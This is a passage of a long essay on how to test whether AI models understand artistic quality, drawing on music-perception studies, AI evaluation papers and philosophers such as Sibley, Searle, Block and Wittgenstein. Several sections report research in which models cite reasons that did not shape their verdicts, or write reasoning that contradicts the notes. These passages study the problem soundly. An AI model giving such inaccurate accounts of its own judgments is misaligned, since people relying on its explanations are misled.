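In this test, nobody has reviewed the music and none of the composers is famous. The scale should be newly invented, because Kathios and colleagues put their Bohlen–Pierce melodies online, where a developer could have collected them. It should also avoid intervals close to familiar ones. *Is Harmonicity a Misnomer for Cultural Familiarity in Consonance Preferences?* points out that listeners tolerate notes that are 20 to 45 hundredths of a semitone out of tune, so they may hear a strange interval as a familiar one played badly. Four of the 12 Bohlen–Pierce intervals smaller than a tripling of frequency are within 20 hundredths of a semitone of an interval on the piano.

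A model could also fail because it can't hear the pitches accurately. Researchers should first check that it can tell the two endings apart, and give a text version of the melodies to models that can't. They can also look for learning that doesn't show in ratings. In *Learning unfamiliar pitch intervals*, Leung and Dean (2018) designed a test that measures what people have learned about a scale by how quickly they react to a change of tone colour. For a model that predicts music note by note, the probabilities it assigns to the notes would serve the same purpose.

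In half an hour, people probably learn which endings are correct, but not what makes one correct melody better than another. To study that, the composer would have to write both lively and dull melodies within the rules, and listeners would have to return for several weeks. If the listeners gradually came to agree on which melodies were good, they would have formed a standard that no existing text describes, and researchers could compare the model's judgments with it.

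### What training changes

People without music lessons also learn much from ordinary listening. In a 2006 review, the psychologists Emmanuel Bigand and Bénédicte Poulin-Charronnat argued that this makes them "experienced listeners", who often match musicians in forming expectations, following tension and learning new styles. Musicians keep an advantage when they have to identify something explicitly. This fits the results on altered music, where both groups were about equally sensitive to shuffled pieces, but musicians were better at detecting a note outside the key.

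Training also changes what people attend to. In *Global-local temporal auditory processing*, listeners heard short sequences of notes. Non-musicians were better at detecting changes to the overall pattern and musicians at detecting changes to the detail, although some non-musicians resembled the musicians. Kivy thought practice taught listeners to hear larger designs as well as detail, but these sequences were too short to test that. The overlap between the groups still suggests choosing expert listeners by what they can hear rather than by their years of lessons.

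Musicians and untrained listeners differ more in what they like. In Lalitte and Bigand's study, musicians rated the unaltered contemporary pieces much higher than untrained listeners did, and the popular pieces slightly lower.

Expert and lay readers can also disagree about writing by AI. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked both groups to compare short passages in the style of well-known authors without telling them which were by people. When the models worked only from prompts, the experts strongly preferred the human writers, while lay readers were divided. After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, the experts favoured its passages, and lay readers shifted the same way. The experts can't have been objecting simply to machine authorship, since they favoured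 the model's passages once the prose changed.

A developer who tested the prompted models only on lay readers would have missed the experts' objection, and averaging the two groups' judgments would have produced a standard that neither group held.

### The agreement ceiling

Even within one group, people disagree, which limits how well any judge can predict their ratings. Suppose a panel's average rating of each work has one part that another panel of the same kind would reproduce, and another that comes from the particular people who took part and their moods that day. The reliability of the average is the share of its variance that comes from the reproducible part. A judge who knew that part exactly would still miss the rest, so

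highest expected correlation = √reliability.

The agreement ceiling is the highest correlation with a panel's average ratings that any judge can be expected to reach. If those averages have a reliability of 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, the square root of 0.64. A model whose ratings correlate with the averages at 0.72 has therefore reached 90% of the ceiling.

Reliability rises with the number of raters. If there are k raters and any two of them correlate at r on average,

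reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The table gives the resulting ceilings.

| Correlation between two raters | One rater | Four raters | Sixteen raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

In the top right case, people hardly agree, yet the average of 16 of them is fairly stable. A typical member of that panel would correlate with the average of the other 15 at only 0.25. A model that reached 0.5 would double that correlation but still fall well short of the ceiling, so doing better than a human rater can be a low standard.

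The highest score a model could reach is at least as high as an individual expert's. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's study, the experts agreed with one another far more than the models agreed with them, so disagreement among the experts isn't enough to explain the models' low scores.

The ceiling also depends on the kind of work. Schepman, Rodway and colleagues, in *Shared liking and association valence for representational art but not abstract art*, examined the finding that viewers agree more about pictures of recognisable things than about abstract ones. A model with the same correlation for both might be close to the ceiling on abstract art and far from it on representational art, so researchers should report a ceiling for each.

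A reliable panel can still be wrong. If every rater favours long stories, they will agree closely, the ceiling set by their agreement will be high, and a model that counts words may come near it. A model can even exceed the ceiling if it shares the raters' accidental errors, for example if both were given the works in the same order and that order affected their ratings.

### Experts, the public and other cultures

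Hume would have chosen the experts. With the Chinese poems, a panel of casual readers might have missed the broken rules as completely as the models did. Experts have also compared many works, so an effect that impresses a newcomer may seem routine to them.

However, expertise doesn't protect people from the influences that make public taste suspect. The students who had studied art history preferred the more reproduced paintings as much as everyone else did. Expert taste can also carry status. Nguyen describes a technology startup where senior designers, dressed in Issey Miyake, earned trust for their taste as well as their work. She adds that people like and value those with good taste, which is a reason to adopt approved opinions. Experts are also expensive, so their panels are often tiny, as with the Chinese poems.

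A public panel is easier to enlarge and represents the people most works are for. If a songwriter wants to know whether commuters will enjoy a chorus, commuters are the right judges, and a professor's opinion that it is trite doesn't settle the question. Untrained listeners are also more competent than their vocabulary suggests, as Bigand and Poulin-Charronnat argued. But the public's votes reflect what people have encountered most often, and people may need to see or hear a work several times before they notice what is wrong with it, as the Kinkade experiment suggests.

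Neither kind of panel is enough if its members come from a different musical culture than the pieces they judge. According to *Expectations in culturally unfamiliar music*, people tend to hear an unfamiliar scale as an odd version of their own, and may fail to notice a wrong note in it. Tuning begins to affect infants' perception this way between 6 and 12 months of age. A hundred Western listeners could therefore agree closely about Javanese gamelan pieces, producing a high ceiling, while missing mistakes that any practised gamelan listener would hear.

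Some preferences vary less across cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that people in many places like saturated blue and dislike colours they associate with faeces and vomit, though Japanese participants liked dark red less than others did. It adds that a general liking for blue is no reason to prefer a blue picture, since muddy brown may be right for another picture. Kathios and colleagues' results suggest that people in different cultures also learn music in similar ways, but they may still end up with different standards because they have learned from different music.

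A culture doesn't have one standard either. Court musicians and teenagers in the same city may disagree about a song more than two conservatory students on different continents do. Researchers who recruit a panel "from the culture" still have to choose which of its members to ask, and they often don't explain their choice.

People who know a work's tradition and have shown that they can hear or see the relevant features are the best judges of how well made it is. Their knowledge of the category matters for the reasons Walton gave. The intended audience is the best panel for predicting enjoyment. If developers average ratings from anyone available and call the result "quality", it doesn't clearly measure either how well made the work is or how much its audience will enjoy it.

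### Predicting who will disagree

A test can use more than one panel by asking the model to predict how each group will rate a work and where the groups will differ. This makes better use of their disagreement than averaging the ratings, which would hide it.

Suppose 30% of the variance in individual ratings comes from preferences that everyone shares, 34% from preferences that trained or untrained listeners share only with their own group, and 36% from personal taste and chance. A model that gives each work a single rating can reach a correlation with individual ratings of at most √0.30, or 0.55. A model that is told each listener's group, and accurately predicts a separate rating for each group, can reach √0.64, or 0.80. Having some people rate the works twice would show how much of the remaining 36% is stable personal taste, which a model could also learn to predict.

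Some disagreements about music appear to be systematic. In *The association between liking, learning and creativity in music*, people learned an invented musical grammar and then rated melodies ending on notes of varying probability. More creative people preferred endings of intermediate probability, while less creative people preferred more probable ones. Someone who knew only the average preference would have mispredicted many people's preferences.

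Differences between groups are harder to measure than the ratings themselves. If two panels each have a reliability of 0.8, and their averages have equal variances and correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the difference between them is

(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

The ceiling for predicting which panel will rate a work higher, and by how much, is then √0.5, or 0.71, compared with 0.89 for predicting either panel alone. Enlarging both panels until their reliability is 0.95 would raise the first ceiling to about 0.91.

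A model could still do fairly well by relying on the stereotype that experts prefer whatever is difficult. To rule this out, researchers should compare works within a genre, such as two atonal pieces of similar length and density, where musicians prefer one and untrained listeners have no preference. They should also ask the model which feature the groups will disagree about, and then change that feature. If a poem in a five-character form has one line of seven characters, the model should predict that specialists will mark it down and that readers who don't know the form will not. Correcting the line should close the gap between the groups. Giving the poem a more hackneyed theme should lower both groups' ratings, though perhaps not equally.

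A good market researcher could pass this test without sharing either group's taste, but would have to know what each group responds to in the works. A judge that relied on one cue, such as polish or fame, would predict the same preference for both groups.

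## Testing whether the reasons given for a verdict are the right ones

A critic, unlike a market researcher, has to reach a verdict of her own and defend it by pointing to something in the work, such as the bar where the accompaniment drops out. Language models write defences like this on request, but the feature a model cites may have had no influence on its verdict, or may have influenced it without making the work any better.

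### Why no list of features is enough

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the philosopher Frank Sibley distinguished remarks that anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can make, such as that a picture uses pale blues or a fugue inverts its theme, from remarks that take taste, such as that the picture is serene or the fugue tightly knit. Sibley accepted that serenity depends on features like the pale blues, but he argued that no list of such features, however long, guarantees it.

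He contrasted "delicate" with "intelligent". Intelligence has no exact definition, but if a person masters facts, marshals evidence and solves chess problems, we eventually can't deny that she is intelligent. No description of a vase can establish in this way that it is delicate. A pale, slim, gently curved vase may still look insipid when we see it, because insipid things have much the same features as delicate ones. The colour that makes one painting delicate may also spoil another. But descriptions can rule some qualities out. For example, a picture that consists only of a few pale bars on a fawn ground can't be garish.

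Sibley then imagined a man who hides his lack of taste by working out rules from what other people call delicate. He often says the right thing, but a slight change to an object can make his rules give the wrong answer. Anyone could also make up an explanation that would convince him a clumsy vase was delicate. Sibley thought this man had not even begun to grasp what delicacy is.

Sibley's argument doesn't rule out a model that can recognise delicacy. It is about conditions that someone could state and apply, and a neural network trained on thousands of vases doesn't work from a stated list. Delicacy depends on what is visible, so the network's ratings could still closely match how delicate the vases are. But the argument does mean that a model can recite sound principles without being able to see the quality they describe.

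Sibley set aside verdicts about how good a work is, which the American philosopher Arnold Isenberg had discussed ten years earlier in "Critical Communication" (1949). A critic who says a painting is good because of its outline seems to rely on a general rule about outlines, but Isenberg thought criticism had no such rules. Sibley quotes Isenberg's claim that criticism does not contain "a single purely descriptive statement" that would assure him in advance of liking a work more, though Sibley found this claim questionable.

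One of Isenberg's examples is a description of El Greco's *The Burial of the Count of Orgaz* that compares the outline of the foreground figures to a violently rising and falling wave. The description leads the viewer's eye along this particular outline, and what she sees there completes the description's meaning. The critic can't mean that wavy outlines improve pictures, since many bad pictures have them. For Isenberg, criticism succeeds when it gets other people to perceive what the critic perceived.

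Eighteenth-century writers doubted that anyone could prove beauty by rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) quotes Kant, who says "I will stop my ears" if someone cites the rules of famous critics to prove a poem beautiful. Hume also traced taste to feeling, but he thought we often need to reason a good deal first to understand what we are judging.

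The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills treats aesthetic understanding as an ability. A person who has it can see what gives a work its merit, explain this in her own words, and do the same with new works. Someone who has only read that a novel's ending redeems its slow middle may know this is true without having the ability. If Sibley is right, no rule will let her apply what she learned about one novel to the next, so she has to look at each one afresh.

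Hills's account is more demanding than the working definition of understanding, which requires only that verdicts depend on the right features. A fine violinist may be unable to explain why one phrasing is better than another, and a test shouldn't fail her for that. She could still point to where the difference is.

A model trained on criticism can easily recite principles. "The melody gains from the contrast between its phrases" is true of so many good tunes that a model could write it without hearing one. Pointing to the right place in the music is harder. A three-minute piece at 96 beats a minute, with four beats to the bar, has 72 bars, so a random guess would land within one bar of the right one about 4% of the time. A model that always pointed two-thirds of the way through might do better, because climaxes often come late. Testers could measure this advantage by asking the model for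 the bar without supplying the music.

### Critiques that resemble everyone's

Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, studied 1,227 photographs from an online forum where photographers ask for criticism. For each photograph, they kept the three critiques that forum users had voted highest. They had nine models critique each photograph three times, then used four automatic measures to compare each model critique with the most similar human one. For a human baseline, they compared each human critique with the other two in the same way.

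| Measure | What it compares | Qwen2-VL-7B | GPT-5.5 | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Shared sequences of words | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| BERTScore | Words matched by meaning in context | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.114 |
| Sentence embedding | Overall topic | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.514 |
| BLEURT | Learned estimate of equivalent meaning | −0.601 | −0.880 | −1.077 |

Higher scores mean greater similarity, even on BLEURT, where all the scores are negative. All nine models scored above the human baseline on the last two measures, but none did on the first two.

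The last two rows seem to show models agreeing with people better than people agree with one another. Ghiasvand and colleagues call this a measurement artifact. Suppose one person comments on a photograph's horizon, another on a distracting shadow and a third on the crop. Their critiques have little in common, so a critique that mentions all three faults will resemble each of them more than they resemble one another, even if its author doesn't know which fault matters.

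The models tended to mention everything. At least 97% of each model's critiques discussed composition, compared with 48% of people's, and 61% to 83% discussed mood, compared with about 11% of people's. The researchers counted these with a keyword search that missed more mentions in people's short, informal comments, so the real gaps are probably smaller. Length doesn't fully explain the gaps, because when seven of the models were asked for 30 to 60 words, close to the human average of 54, over 90% of their critiques still discussed composition.

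A critique that mentions more aspects is more likely to match a person's by chance. If the person comments on two of seven aspects, a critique that covers six at random will include both 71% of the time, compared with only 5% for a critique that covers two at random.

Much of the similarity also came from the title and description the photographer had posted. In a test on 500 of the posts, GPT-5.5 scored 0.651 on the sentence-embedding measure with the right photograph and 0.579 with no photograph, still above the human baseline of 0.514. A wrong photograph lowered its score to 0.541, so the model uses the image, but the image accounts for little of the score.

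Some scores also changed with the length of the critique. When the researchers asked Gemma 4 31B for 20 to 45 words instead of 50 to 150, its BERTScore on the same photographs rose from 0.103 to 0.175, well above the human baseline. BLEURT scored the small Qwen2-VL-7B above GPT-5.5, but all four language-model judges in the study preferred GPT-5.5's critiques to people's far more often than they preferred Qwen's to people's.

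Two human annotators also compared 150 pairs of critiques, one by a person and one by a model. On average, they rated the similarity in substance 2.59 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means "mostly different". Competent critics disagree about what a photograph needs, so this doesn't show that the models gave bad reasons. The language-model judges' views on usefulness don't settle whether the reasons were good either. GPT-4o preferred InternVL3-8B's critiques to people's in 81% of pairs, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 9% of the same pairs. All four judges preferred GPT-5.5's critiques at least 85% of the time, so the best models may well give useful advice, but that advice needn't explain why a model rated a photograph as it did.

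### Right answers with wrong workings

Reasons about music are sometimes easy to check against the notes. Carone and colleagues did this with the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before answering the MUSE listening questions. In one task, the model had to choose the more syncopated of two rhythms, meaning the one with more accents off the beat. It was right in 37 of 60 trials, and in all 37 its reasoning supported its answer, but it counted the off-beat notes correctly in only four.

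Wrong counts can still lead to a right answer. If two rhythms have five and eight off-beat notes and the model counts three and six, it will still choose the more syncopated one. A person might also hear which rhythm is more syncopated and then miscount when explaining the choice. However, guessing would give about 30 right answers out of 60, so the model's score is little evidence that it heard the difference and then miscounted.

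Its accounts of harmony were also unreliable. In 27 trials it described a change of key, but it identified the exact change only once and was off by an average of three steps of the scale. When comparing chord sequences, it correctly identified I–V–vi–IV, an extremely common progression in pop songs, 19 times, but it never correctly identified I–IV–V. A model that tended to name a familiar progression regardless of what it heard would produce this pattern. Newer models may do better, and anyone with the scores can check their reasoning the same way.

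### Removing what the model cited

A reason can be true of a work without having influenced the verdict. The model judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested rarely mentioned the invented labels that influenced their verdicts, and Moëll found that the qualities a model listed as important differed from those that affected its ratings. Researchers therefore need to check a model's reasons without relying on its own explanations.

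Critics already use a version of this check. One method Sibley lists is to imagine a change. A critic might say, for example, that a picture would have fallen flat if the painter had used a lighter yellow and placed it further to the right. With newly written music, a researcher can actually make the change.

Suppose a composer writes 60 short pieces and software performs them. The model rates each piece out of 10. In a separate session, it identifies the one feature that most improves the piece and where it occurs. An arranger who hasn't seen the ratings then makes two altered versions of each piece, one without the cited feature, perhaps a rising inner voice in bar 14, and one without a feature the model didn't mention. The arranger chooses the second feature so that both edits change about the same number of notes and are equally easy to notice. The model rates each version in a new session,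 so that its earlier critique can't influence the rating.

effect of the reason = drop without the cited feature − drop without the other feature

If the rating drops by 1.4 points without the inner voice and 0.5 without the other feature, the effect is 0.9. The effect would be zero for a model that marked down every change equally.

Trained listeners rate the same versions, because a reason that influenced the model may still be a bad one. The table shows how to interpret the results. "Effect" means that removing the cited feature lowers ratings more than removing the other feature does.

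| | Effect on listeners | No effect on listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the model | A good reason that influenced its verdict | A poor reason that influenced its verdict |
| No effect on the model | A good reason that it only recited | A poor reason that it only recited |

A well-read imitator would often land in the bottom left. But a reason can also appear to have no effect when two features serve the same purpose. Suppose both the harmony and a crescendo prepare a climax, and the model rates the piece at 8.0. The rating falls to 7.8 without the harmonic preparation, 7.7 without the crescendo, and 5.5 without either. Removing each feature alone would suggest that neither mattered much, so the arranger should also remove likely substitutes together.

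The same materials can test whether the model applies its reason to new cases, as Hills requires. The arranger could add a rising inner voice to ten other pieces, some that it would enrich and others that it would clutter. Before hearing the results, the model would predict which pieces listeners will think the added voice improves. A model that had only learned that inner voices are good would predict an improvement in all ten.

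### Giving the critique to a listener

If Isenberg was right that criticism directs perception, a good critique should help another person hear something she would otherwise miss. Researchers can test this with passages that contain a feature most people overlook at first.

A listener hears a passage twice while reading a short critique limited to one feature of it. She then hears two unlabelled versions, both in a new key and on a different instrument. One is complete and the other lacks the feature, and she chooses the one that matches the original. Some listeners read the model's critique and others read a musician's. A third group is told only when to listen closely, because any critique that names a bar gives at least that much help.

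Suppose listeners who are told only when to listen choose correctly 62% of the time, those given the model's critique 70%, and those given the musician's 82%. The model's description would then have added 8 percentage points and the musician's 20. With about 550 answers from each group, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 8 points.

The blind comparison is needed because people are suggestible. Many listeners who read that a passage sounds yearning will report that it does. The researcher can check for this by including some critiques that describe a feature the passage doesn't have. Listeners may say they hear the feature, but the critique won't help them tell the two versions apart.

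In *Aesthetic Communication*, Page (2025) argues that detailed criticism usually fails unless the recipient knows the work and can reach a shared understanding of it with the critic. His example is the art historian T. J. Clark's account of a landscape by Poussin, in which the bright figure of a woman on a path balances the darkness around a man killed by a snake. The word "balanced" fits thousands of pictures and doesn't convey the particular balance Clark saw in this one. The listeners in the test should therefore know the style and hear the passage as they read. If even the musician's critique doesn't help them, we learn little from the model's failure to help.

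Choosing the right version shows that a listener has heard the inner voice, which according to Sibley requires only normal hearing. She may still not hear how it affects the passage, so she should also rate both versions for the quality the critique claimed, such as tenderness. If the critique worked, the gap between her ratings should be larger than it is for listeners who read no description.

The test could also measure enjoyment. *Must Reasons be Either Theoretical or Practical?* argues that the debate about criticism that Sibley and Isenberg helped to start rests on the mistaken assumption that every reason is a reason to believe or do something. If critics also offer reasons to appreciate a work, a successful critique may change how much a listener enjoys the passage as well as what she notices.

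### People misreport their reasons too

Human critics might also fail the removal test. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials they secretly swapped it for the other one. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they defended a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness, and in 2010 they found it again in shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea, who noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

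Sibley's man without taste is easy to fool with an invented explanation, but these participants supplied the explanations themselves. However, they had little at stake and had only just seen the faces and tasted the jams. A conductor who had studied a symphony for years would presumably notice if she were given the wrong recording of it.

Asking for reasons can also change the judgment. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students rate five jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams correlated with the experts' at 0.55 on average. Among students who first wrote why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was only 0.11. The students who wrote reasons may have given too much weight to whatever was easiest to put into words. The removal test therefore collects ratings and reasons in separate sessions.

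A false explanation therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding, just as the shoppers' explanations don't prove that they can't taste jam. The fairest comparison is to give musicians the removal test too, with several weeks between versions so they forget the details. If removing the features each cites changes the musicians' ratings by 0.9 points and the model's by 0.8, the model reports its reasons about as accurately as the musicians do.

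Misreporting matters less in the listener test because that test doesn't depend on why the critic reached a verdict. A musician who is wrong about why she judged a piece as she did can still direct a listener to the right bar of the music.

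## Whether behaviour alone can settle the question

Whether a model's poem or song passes as human reveals little about the model's standards. Many people would still use this test, which is simpler than asking for verdicts and reasons, because they assume that nobody could write a good haiku without knowing what makes one good. Some philosophers reject all such behavioural tests, arguing that no behaviour, however impressive, could show understanding.

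### Passing as human

Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, mixed haiku by six models with prize-winning haiku and gave them to 144 students at Japanese universities. Each student read six poems by people and six by one model, rated them, and said whether a person or an AI had written each. The haiku had to follow the traditional pattern of 5, 7 and 5 morae (short units of sound) and include a word for the season, and the researchers discarded any draft that didn't.

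| Model | Students' correct answers about authorship | Drafts that followed both rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.3% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 50.3% | 100% |
| StableLM-7B | 52.4% | 62.5% |
| LLM-JP | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | 61.1% | 83.3% |
| LLaMA-2 | 67.0% | 78.6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the students could not tell the first three models' haiku from people's. The published figures imply that they called GPT-5's haiku human 77 times out of 144 and the prize-winning haiku human 75 times.

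The last column shows that passing reveals little about a model's grasp of the form. StableLM-7B passed even though more than a third of its drafts broke a rule, because the students never saw those drafts. LLM-JP was easier to spot, although none of its drafts broke a rule.

Students tended to say a person had written a poem if they liked it. Each step up in liking multiplied the odds of that answer by 1.72, which would raise a 50% chance to 63%, but slightly lowered the odds of being right. Students may also have rated some poems higher because they already believed a person had written them.

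Alan Turing, who proposed the best-known behavioural test in 1950, imagined an examiner asking the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. The author replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would, and the author answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. This demands more of a model than producing a finished poem, because it has to judge alternatives to its own words.

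### Writing, choosing and explaining

People usually find judging easier than making, and many good critics write poor poems. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that the reverse is true of models. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a conversation, in which a model could either write an answer or pick the right one from a list. On ten of the sets, at least one of the models beat people at writing but trailed them at picking. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the wrong ones were off topic, but did so only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

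Those models are now old, and their tasks had correct answers. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used stories instead, 100 from an online forum and 100 by five newer models, including GPT-5.2. Readers rated the stories' creativity on a five-point scale. The human stories averaged 3.16 and the models' stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model used as a judge, gave all the models' stories a 5. On the human stories, its creativity ratings had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the readers' ratings, and its surprise ratings had almost none (0.01).

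Each story had only about two readers, so the highest agreement a judge could reach with them was low. But disagreement among readers can't explain why a judge would give 100 different stories the same mark. Tutone and colleagues describe this as self-preference, although Llama had written none of the stories. The gap is between some models' writing and another model's judging, so it doesn't show that any one model writes better than it judges.

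Conversely, a single model can be better at judging stories than at writing them. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen3 models wrote several stories from the same prompt, compared them in pairs and picked the best. GPT-5.2, used as the judge of quality, preferred the chosen stories to ones the same model had written without choosing. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for the bigger model. GPT-5.2 may share the smaller models' biases, but people also chose the stories of a Qwen3 model trained on its own comparisons over the original model's 70.5% of the time.

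These findings are compatible, because a model can choose better than it writes and still choose worse than people do. Choosing better than it writes is also a low standard. If the quality of a model's drafts follows a bell curve, the best of four will on average be about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. A judge whose scores correlate with quality at 0.3 will still pick a draft that is on average about 0.31 standard deviations above the mean (0.3 × 1.03). Even a judge that only counted words would pick better-than-average drafts if longer drafts tended to be better.

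Models can also state a standard and then fail to apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40% of the time both when writing an example and when editing one. They also misclassified just over a quarter of examples, where guessing would misclassify half. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and then correctly said that those words don't rhyme.

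The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways, which a handful of good questions can detect. A model may misunderstand in ways that no examiner has thought of. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study had no human baseline. This is a fair reason not to treat the 40% as a measure of how far models fall short of people. But it's hard to imagine a person offering "out" and "soft" as a rhyme if they can explain the rhyme scheme and hear that the two words don't rhyme.

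All seven models are dated, and newer ones may fail less often. The results are still a reason to test separately whether a model can explain a standard, recognise when a work meets it, and fix a work that doesn't.

### Searle's room and Block's table

Suppose a model passed all of these tests. Two famous thought experiments suggest that it might still understand nothing.

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in notes in Chinese, and the rulebook tells him which characters to send back, going only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Critics replied that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese. Searle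 answered that he could memorise the book and leave the room, and he still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant.

In a musical version of the Chinese room, the slips would contain recordings written out as numbers, and Searle would send back verdicts without hearing the music. If his argument works, he doesn't understand the music. But Searle assumes the answers are good and doesn't specify how the rulebook produces them. One rulebook might measure how clean the sound is, while another might work out how a theme relates to its return. Tests with new pieces can distinguish these rulebooks. Only the second would show understanding by the working definition, though Searle could accept all the test results and still reject that definition.

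In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test by looking up its answers. Only a finite number of typed conversations can fit into an hour, so he imagined programmers writing out every sensible one and storing them all in the machine. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the current one so far and sends the next line. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

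One reply is that no real table could cover cases that a tester chooses after the table is finished. There are 12³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁴, possible tunes of just 32 equal-length notes drawn from 12 pitches. A machine that had stored a billion verdicts a second since the Big Bang would have covered about one in 80 million of them. Even if a table held half of all the tunes, the chance that it held all 40 tunes a tester picked at random would be about one in a trillion.

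Block knew that his lookup-table machine was far too big to build, but it only had to be conceivable to show that good behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. Someone testing real models doesn't need a logical guarantee. If a model of limited size judges new tunes well, it can't be relying on a lookup table alone and must be using some regularity that connects tunes with verdicts. That regularity could still be a surface cue such as polish, so the tester has to compare new tunes that are equally polished.

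### Whether understanding requires feeling

Some philosophers would say that a model that feels nothing doesn't understand music, even if it reaches its verdicts in the right way. Jenefer Robinson argues in *Deeper than Reason* (2005) that emotional responses can alert us to what a work expresses before we have thought about it. Kivy held that we recognise sadness in music much as we see it in the face of a St Bernard, without having to feel sad ourselves.

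If two listeners agree about every piece of music, including new ones, down to which bar is weak and which performance is better, but only one of them has ever felt anything when listening, then feeling does not make that listener's judgments more correct. Robinson suggests that feeling is a way of finding out what is in the music. If so, the unmoved listener must have another way that works equally well, because otherwise she would make mistakes that a test could catch.

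The second listener lacks absorption and inward seconding, the two marks on Levinson's list that concern experience. These losses don't make her a less accurate judge, but they could still matter for other reasons. If the acquaintance principle requires felt experience as well as hearing the work, her verdicts may not count as aesthetic judgments at all. She also has little reason to go to a concert.

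Some people resemble the second listener. In 2014, Ernest Mas-Herrero, Josep Marco-Pallarés and colleagues described healthy people who took little pleasure in music and showed no physical response to it, though they perceived music and responded to winning money normally. Researchers could ask such people which of two unfamiliar performances is better. If they did as well as other listeners with similar training, it would be hard to argue that a model needs to feel to judge. If they did worse, that would suggest that people use feeling to find out what is in the music, and that a model would need some substitute for feeling.

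### Wittgenstein's tailor

Ludwig Wittgenstein distrusted the idea that understanding is an inner experience accompanying what we say and do. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he remarks that understanding a sentence is more like understanding a musical theme than we might think. If someone asks why a theme swells and slows at a certain point, we can't translate the theme into words, but we might say it is as if someone were drawing a conclusion, or compare it with another theme that has the same pattern.

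In lectures on aesthetics in 1938, Wittgenstein described a man who knows about suits being fitted at the tailor's. The man says that a sleeve is too short, or that the length is right and should be left alone, but he rarely says "marvellous". A good cutter may say nothing and make a chalk mark. On this view, people show appreciation mainly through what they correct, choose and reject, and, with a suit, also by wearing it often.

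One possible test would have the model edit music instead of rating it or giving reasons. A composer could write 80 short pieces, half of which have one weak bar. The model could change one bar in each piece or leave the piece alone, and listeners would compare the original and altered versions without knowing which is which. A model that understood the pieces would improve most of the weak ones and leave most of the good ones alone, whereas a model that had learned only that editors make changes would spoil the good ones.

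Wittgenstein's view challenges the assumption that real understanding must be something hidden behind the corrections. It doesn't refute Block, though, because his machine could store the right corrections too.

His view is also less favourable to models than it may seem. He thought that describing a musical taste requires describing a whole culture, including whether children give concerts. A model that returns a number for each clip takes no part in that culture. He also thought experience mattered. He imagined people who couldn't see an ambiguous drawing first as one thing and then as another, and compared this with lacking a musical ear. Someone without a musical ear does miss something, but the lack usually shows in how they sing, play or talk about music.

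### Looking inside the model

If Block is right that the process matters, researchers need to examine it. Interpretability research tries to work out how activity inside a model produces its answers. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that the findings of this research make it increasingly hard to regard language models as mere imitators.

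In a later paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) explain what such evidence would have to show. They argue that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to a model's answer. On their account, the model understands what it is doing in a particular case if it contains a sound mechanism (one that reflects how the subject really works), the case activates that mechanism correctly, and the mechanism controls the answer.

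Researchers trained a version of GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It was reliable, but it had learned to rely on actors' names that happened to be associated with good or bad reviews in the data. Changing the name often reversed the verdict. By contrast, when Claude 3.5 Haiku read a description of a pregnant patient's symptoms, the description activated an internal feature (a pattern of activity that represents something) for the disease pre-eclampsia. The model then suggested asking about another symptom of that disease. When researchers suppressed the feature, the model suggested asking about a symptom of a different disease.

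Queloz and Beckmann also reinterpret GPT-4o's failed rhyme. The model may have had a reliable mechanism for rhyming that didn't control what it wrote. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether this happened or the model had no such mechanism.

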